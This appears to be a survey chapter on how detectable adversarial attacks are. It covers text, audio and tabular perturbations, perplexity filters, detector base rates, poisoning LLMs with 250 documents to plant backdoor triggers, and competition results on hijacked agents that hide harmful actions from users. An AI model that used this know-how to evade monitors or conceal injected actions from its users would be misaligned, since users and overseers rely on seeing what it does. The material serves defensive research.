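Defenders can also use the rate at which people notice altered images to estimate how likely human checks are to catch an attack. Suppose a company's staff check 1% of incoming pictures and recognise half of the altered ones they see. Each altered picture then has a 0.5% chance of being caught. After 200 altered pictures, the chance that staff have caught at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If nobody can see the changes, these checks catch nothing, and the company has to rely entirely on the classifier.

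## Staying unnoticed in text, sound, tables and repeated queries

A pixel can change by one step in 255 without anybody seeing a difference, but words can't change by such small amounts. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. In audio, speech can cover a faint hiss that becomes audible when the speaker pauses. A table may list ages in years next to incomes in dollars, so a change of 1 means something different in each column.

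### Meaning, grammar and spelling

Morris and colleagues list four limits that an attacker may have to respect when altering a text. The new version should keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay close to the original in spelling, and give readers no reason to suspect a change. Not every attacker needs to meet all four, since readers of a pirated book, for example, don't mind signs of tampering.

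The usual measure of how close two texts are in spelling is edit distance, the number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. It is a poor guide to changes in meaning. Changing "The film was good" to "The film was not good" takes four edits, including the space, and reverses the meaning, while replacing "film" with "movie" takes five and preserves it.

To compare meanings, researchers often use a sentence encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers. If the lists for two texts are a and b, their similarity is

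cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), that is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. Identical texts score 1.

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. One of them, TextFooler, changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 5 "strongly agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack 2.70.

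The team then used human ratings to set stricter limits. Each new word had to have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the old one, and each new sentence at least 0.98. Software also rejected any change that added a grammatical error. These are TextFooler's success rates against BERT, a language model from 2018:

| Texts | Original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
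| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Without it, success rates returned to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points. The other attack's search method was slightly better than TextFooler's when both had the same limits, so TextFooler's higher published success rate came from looser limits.

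Those results cover only synonym swaps against an old model, but later work confirmed that people notice such changes. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people texts from nine attacks. Readers thought a computer had changed 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. They correctly labelled 71.9% of the altered reviews as positive or negative, compared with 88.8% of the originals. Some attacks that counted as successful had therefore changed what the review said.

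Readers saw grammatical errors in 38.9% of the altered texts, but an automatic checker found them in only 17.7%. Morris and colleagues had used the same checker, so their stricter version of TextFooler probably still made errors that people would notice.

Researchers now often ask a language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording prompts, combines such a judge with edit distance, because a high score for preserved meaning is useless if the text has hardly changed. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared its judge with two people on 150 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 between the judge and one person, 0.64 between the judge and the other, and 0.63 between the two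 people. The judge was about as reliable as a person, but people often disagree about whether a meaning has changed.

Attacks on classifiers still produce awkward text. *LBA* (2026) compares five attacks that use few queries, and the best fluency score on film reviews, as judged by GPT-4o, was 38%.

### How predictable are the words?

Software can also look for odd wording by checking how well a language model predicts each token. The usual measure is perplexity, which *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defines using the average negative logarithm of the tokens' probabilities. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

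perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) ÷ N)

Suppose a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. If an attacker replaces the last token with one whose probability is 1/1,024, the perplexity rises to 16.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that blocks prompts with high perplexity. The filter caught every prompt that an automatic search had produced, but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false alarms. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) says technical documents and multilingual text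 can cause them too.

A low perplexity score shows only that a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag the text. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), such a filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts. A person would still immediately recognise a fluent request for a weapon. Perplexity doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed either. *OpenRT* (2026) reports one attack with a perplexity of 17 that succeeded 97.5% of the time and another with a perplexity of 4 that succeeded 25% of the time.

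### Sound that hides other sound

For sound, the simplest measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

ratio = 10 × log₁₀(energy of the original ÷ energy of the perturbation)

*TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on speech recognition, uses a speech-to-perturbation ratio of 27 decibels, so the perturbation has about 1/500 of the speech's energy (10 × log₁₀(500) ≈ 27).

That ratio is an average over the whole recording. Suppose the original sound drops to 1/1,000 of its average energy during a pause, while the added hiss stays the same. The ratio during the pause is 10 × log₁₀(500/1,000), or about −3 decibels, so the hiss has twice the energy of the original sound. *TransferBreaker* reports that its perturbations may be faintly audible in pauses, even though the speech scored 0.97 out of 1 for intelligibility.

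In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner instead compare the loudest point of the perturbation with that of the original audio. This measure also does not account for when the noise occurs.

Limits based on human hearing work better. A loud sound can mask quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, making them inaudible. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used masking to limit audible changes. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) divided each recording into short overlapping pieces and calculated how loud an added sound could be at each frequency before people would hear it. The attack then reduced any part of the perturbation above that threshold.

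They tested the result on listeners recruited online, alongside Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack, which limited only the size of the perturbation. Both attacks made the speech recogniser output the attacker's chosen sentence every time.

| Listeners' answer | Unaltered sound | Masked attack | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This clip contains noise" | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| "This clip is identical to the original" | 85% | 76% | 24% |

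The masked attack was hard to notice on its own and slightly easier next to the original. But when the team made the perturbation strong enough to work despite echoes in a simulated room, 83% of listeners heard noise, compared with 6% for unaltered sound.

Masking has done worse in other listening tests. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners rated 82% of the originals as clean but only 36% of the masked examples. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues therefore lowered the calculated thresholds by 12 decibels, which allows about a sixteenth of the energy. They used an even tighter limit in a test with 15 audio and multimedia researchers.

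Each participant heard an altered clip and its original, then had to say which of the two matched a third clip. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This gap was not statistically significant, but the test was too small to show that nobody could hear the noise. If participants guessed whenever they couldn't hear the difference, a score of 59% would mean they heard it about 18% of the time (18% + 82%/2 = 59%).

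### Tables must still add up

An attacker who alters a row in a table has to produce a row that could exist. A customer's recorded age can't fall from one year to the next, and totals have to match their parts. Here are two changes to a loan record:

| | Monthly payment | Months | Total to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $500 | 36 | $18,000 |
| Small change | $500 | 36 | $17,900 |
| Large change | $500 | 48 | $24,000 |

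The small change produces an impossible record, because 36 payments of $500 come to $18,000, and a simple automatic check would always catch it. The large change passes the same check. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, notes that, for this reason, the distance measures used for pictures work less well for tables.

*CaFA* (2025) reports a feasible success rate, which counts an attack only if the model misclassifies the altered row and the row obeys the table's rules. If an attack fools a model on 80 of 100 rows but only 20 of those obey the rules, the ordinary success rate is 80% and the feasible one is 20%.

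A table row can be possible and still look suspicious. For example, a loan officer would probably double-check a 19-year-old's income of $400,000. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) accounts for this by multiplying each change by a weight for how likely an expert is to check that entry. If the weight is 0.9 for income and 0.1 for the type of phone, a change in income counts nine times as much as a change in phone type that is the same size on a common scale.

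*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) uses four measures: how many entries changed, how much they changed, how unusual the new row is, and whether the changes affect entries that normally vary little. None of these necessarily reflects what an expert would notice. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) points out that manual checks can stop attacks on critical systems, and cites work with a major bank. It adds that nobody had yet compared the existing measures with human judgement.

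### Why most alarms can be false

An attack may also have to get past a detector, a program that raises an alarm when an input or an agent's behaviour looks suspicious. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that do. An owner who receives an alarm wants to know its precision, the chance that it is real. If attacks make up a share q of all inputs, then

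precision = q × TPR ÷ (q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks. These are the expected results for 100,000 inputs:

| Share of attacks | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

The figures for a 1% share come from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which also notes that acceptable precision depends on what an alarm leads to. A bank can tolerate more false alarms if each one prompts a phone call before a large transfer than if each one blocks a routine call.

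Tests of detectors usually contain a far higher share of attacks than a system's owner would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One detector they built themselves gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless session 87.9% of the time. But when 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was only 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught.

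The team had set that detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data. If it also caught 80% in the test, its false positive rate must have been about 20%. Precision also depended on how many of the chosen harmless sessions resembled attacks, and ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar fall for a prompt injection detector, whose precision was 89.3% when one input in ten was an attack, 43.1% when one in 100 was, and 7.0% when one in 1,000 was. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore reports how many attacks a detector catches when its false positive rate is 1%. Even that rate may be too high for an agent that reads thousands of harmless documents a day.

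### Queries that trigger an alarm

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the number of queries is an incomplete measure of an attack's cost, because a query that the system flags as bad can lead to slower service or a suspended account. The attacker's cost is better described by

cost = all queries × price of a query + flagged queries × penalty for each flag

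Suppose a query costs a tenth of a cent and each flag costs the attacker 50 cents, on average, in replacement accounts:

| | All queries | Flagged queries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1,000 | 500 | $251 |
| Attack B | 5,000 | 50 | $30 |

Attack A uses a fifth as many queries but costs about eight times as much. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who can then limit the account, block it or ask a person to review it.

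False alarms limit how severe the penalty can be. With a false positive rate of 1%, an honest customer who sends 1,000 queries will trigger about ten alarms, so an owner who suspends accounts after the first alarm will soon lose most of their busiest customers.

### 250 documents

In a poisoning attack, an attacker who needs to plant fewer documents in the training data leaves less for the owner to find. Earlier work on large language models assumed that the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model.

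Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a project involving the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

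The attack on the largest model is about 22 times as stealthy as the other attack when measured by the share of the data that is poisoned, but equally stealthy when measured by the number of poisoned documents. The number determines how much attackers have to write and publish, while the share determines how likely owners are to find a poisoned document by sampling.

If the average training document has 1,000 tokens, the smallest model learned from about 12 million documents and the largest from about 260 million. An owner who reads 10,000 of them at random has a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents in the smaller collection and a 1% chance in the larger. Automatic screening has a base-rate problem because poisoned documents are so rare. A filter that caught all 250 but wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless documents would raise about 26,000 false alarms in the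 larger collection, which is 99% of its alarms.

In a related test, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. The team also measured how often the model behaved normally after a phrase that resembled the trigger. A backdoor that reacts to similar phrases is easier to discover by accident. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor. Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for more complicated behaviour or for today's largest models.

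### Agents that don't tell the user

An agent that follows an attacker's planted instruction may mention it in its reply. A user who asked for a summary of their spending might read that the agent has also changed their password. The ordinary attack success rate ignores this, so *Will the User Ever Know?* divides it into two parts:

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

A successful attack is overt if the agent's final reply reveals the attacker's task or its effects, and covert if it doesn't. If an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 tasks and the reply reveals the attack on 15 of those, the covert success rate is 25%. Deciding whether a reply reveals the attack requires a judge, because the agent may mention it indirectly.

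*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that counted concealment as part of success. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included hiding the attack. Each score had to pass a threshold of 7, which the organisers had not tested on the competition's data. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the action check, and two used only the reply check.

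The success rate was 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply. When Opus took the harmful action, it passed that check 23.7% of the time, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini was therefore about eight times as likely as Opus to take the harmful action, but 17 times as likely to do so without telling the user.

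The rates may omit some successes, because attempts that participants didn't submit for judging counted as failures. Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt, and they submitted only about a quarter.

### When detection is the inverse of stealth

If software alone decides what happens to an input, the attacker's chance of going unnoticed is 100% minus the detector's true positive rate. This holds for perplexity filters and automatic checks on tables, if both sides measure the same attacks at the same threshold. An attack that needs many queries has to avoid an alarm each time, so it is less likely to go unnoticed than a single query.

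The relation no longer holds when people have to investigate the alarms. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks but raises so many false alarms that staff can check only a quarter of all alarms, chosen at random. Even if they recognise every real attack they check, they find only 20% of all attacks, and the other 80% go unnoticed. False alarms can therefore help an attacker even when the detector's true positive rate stays the same.

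For a phishing email or a fake review, the attacker has to fool a reader as well as the filter. The filter's owner can't use its detection rate to calculate how many readers will notice the attack, so they need a study like that of Dyrmishi and colleagues. The same is true of a recording played in a room full of people. But if someone types a jailbreak into a chatbot and no person reviews the conversation, it doesn't matter whether a human would find the prompt strange.

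When an agent is hijacked, the user is the person who might notice the attack. The overt success rate gives only an upper limit on how many successful attacks users will notice from the agent's reply. Even if the agent reports that it sent a payment, the user may not read that sentence or realise that they never asked for the payment.
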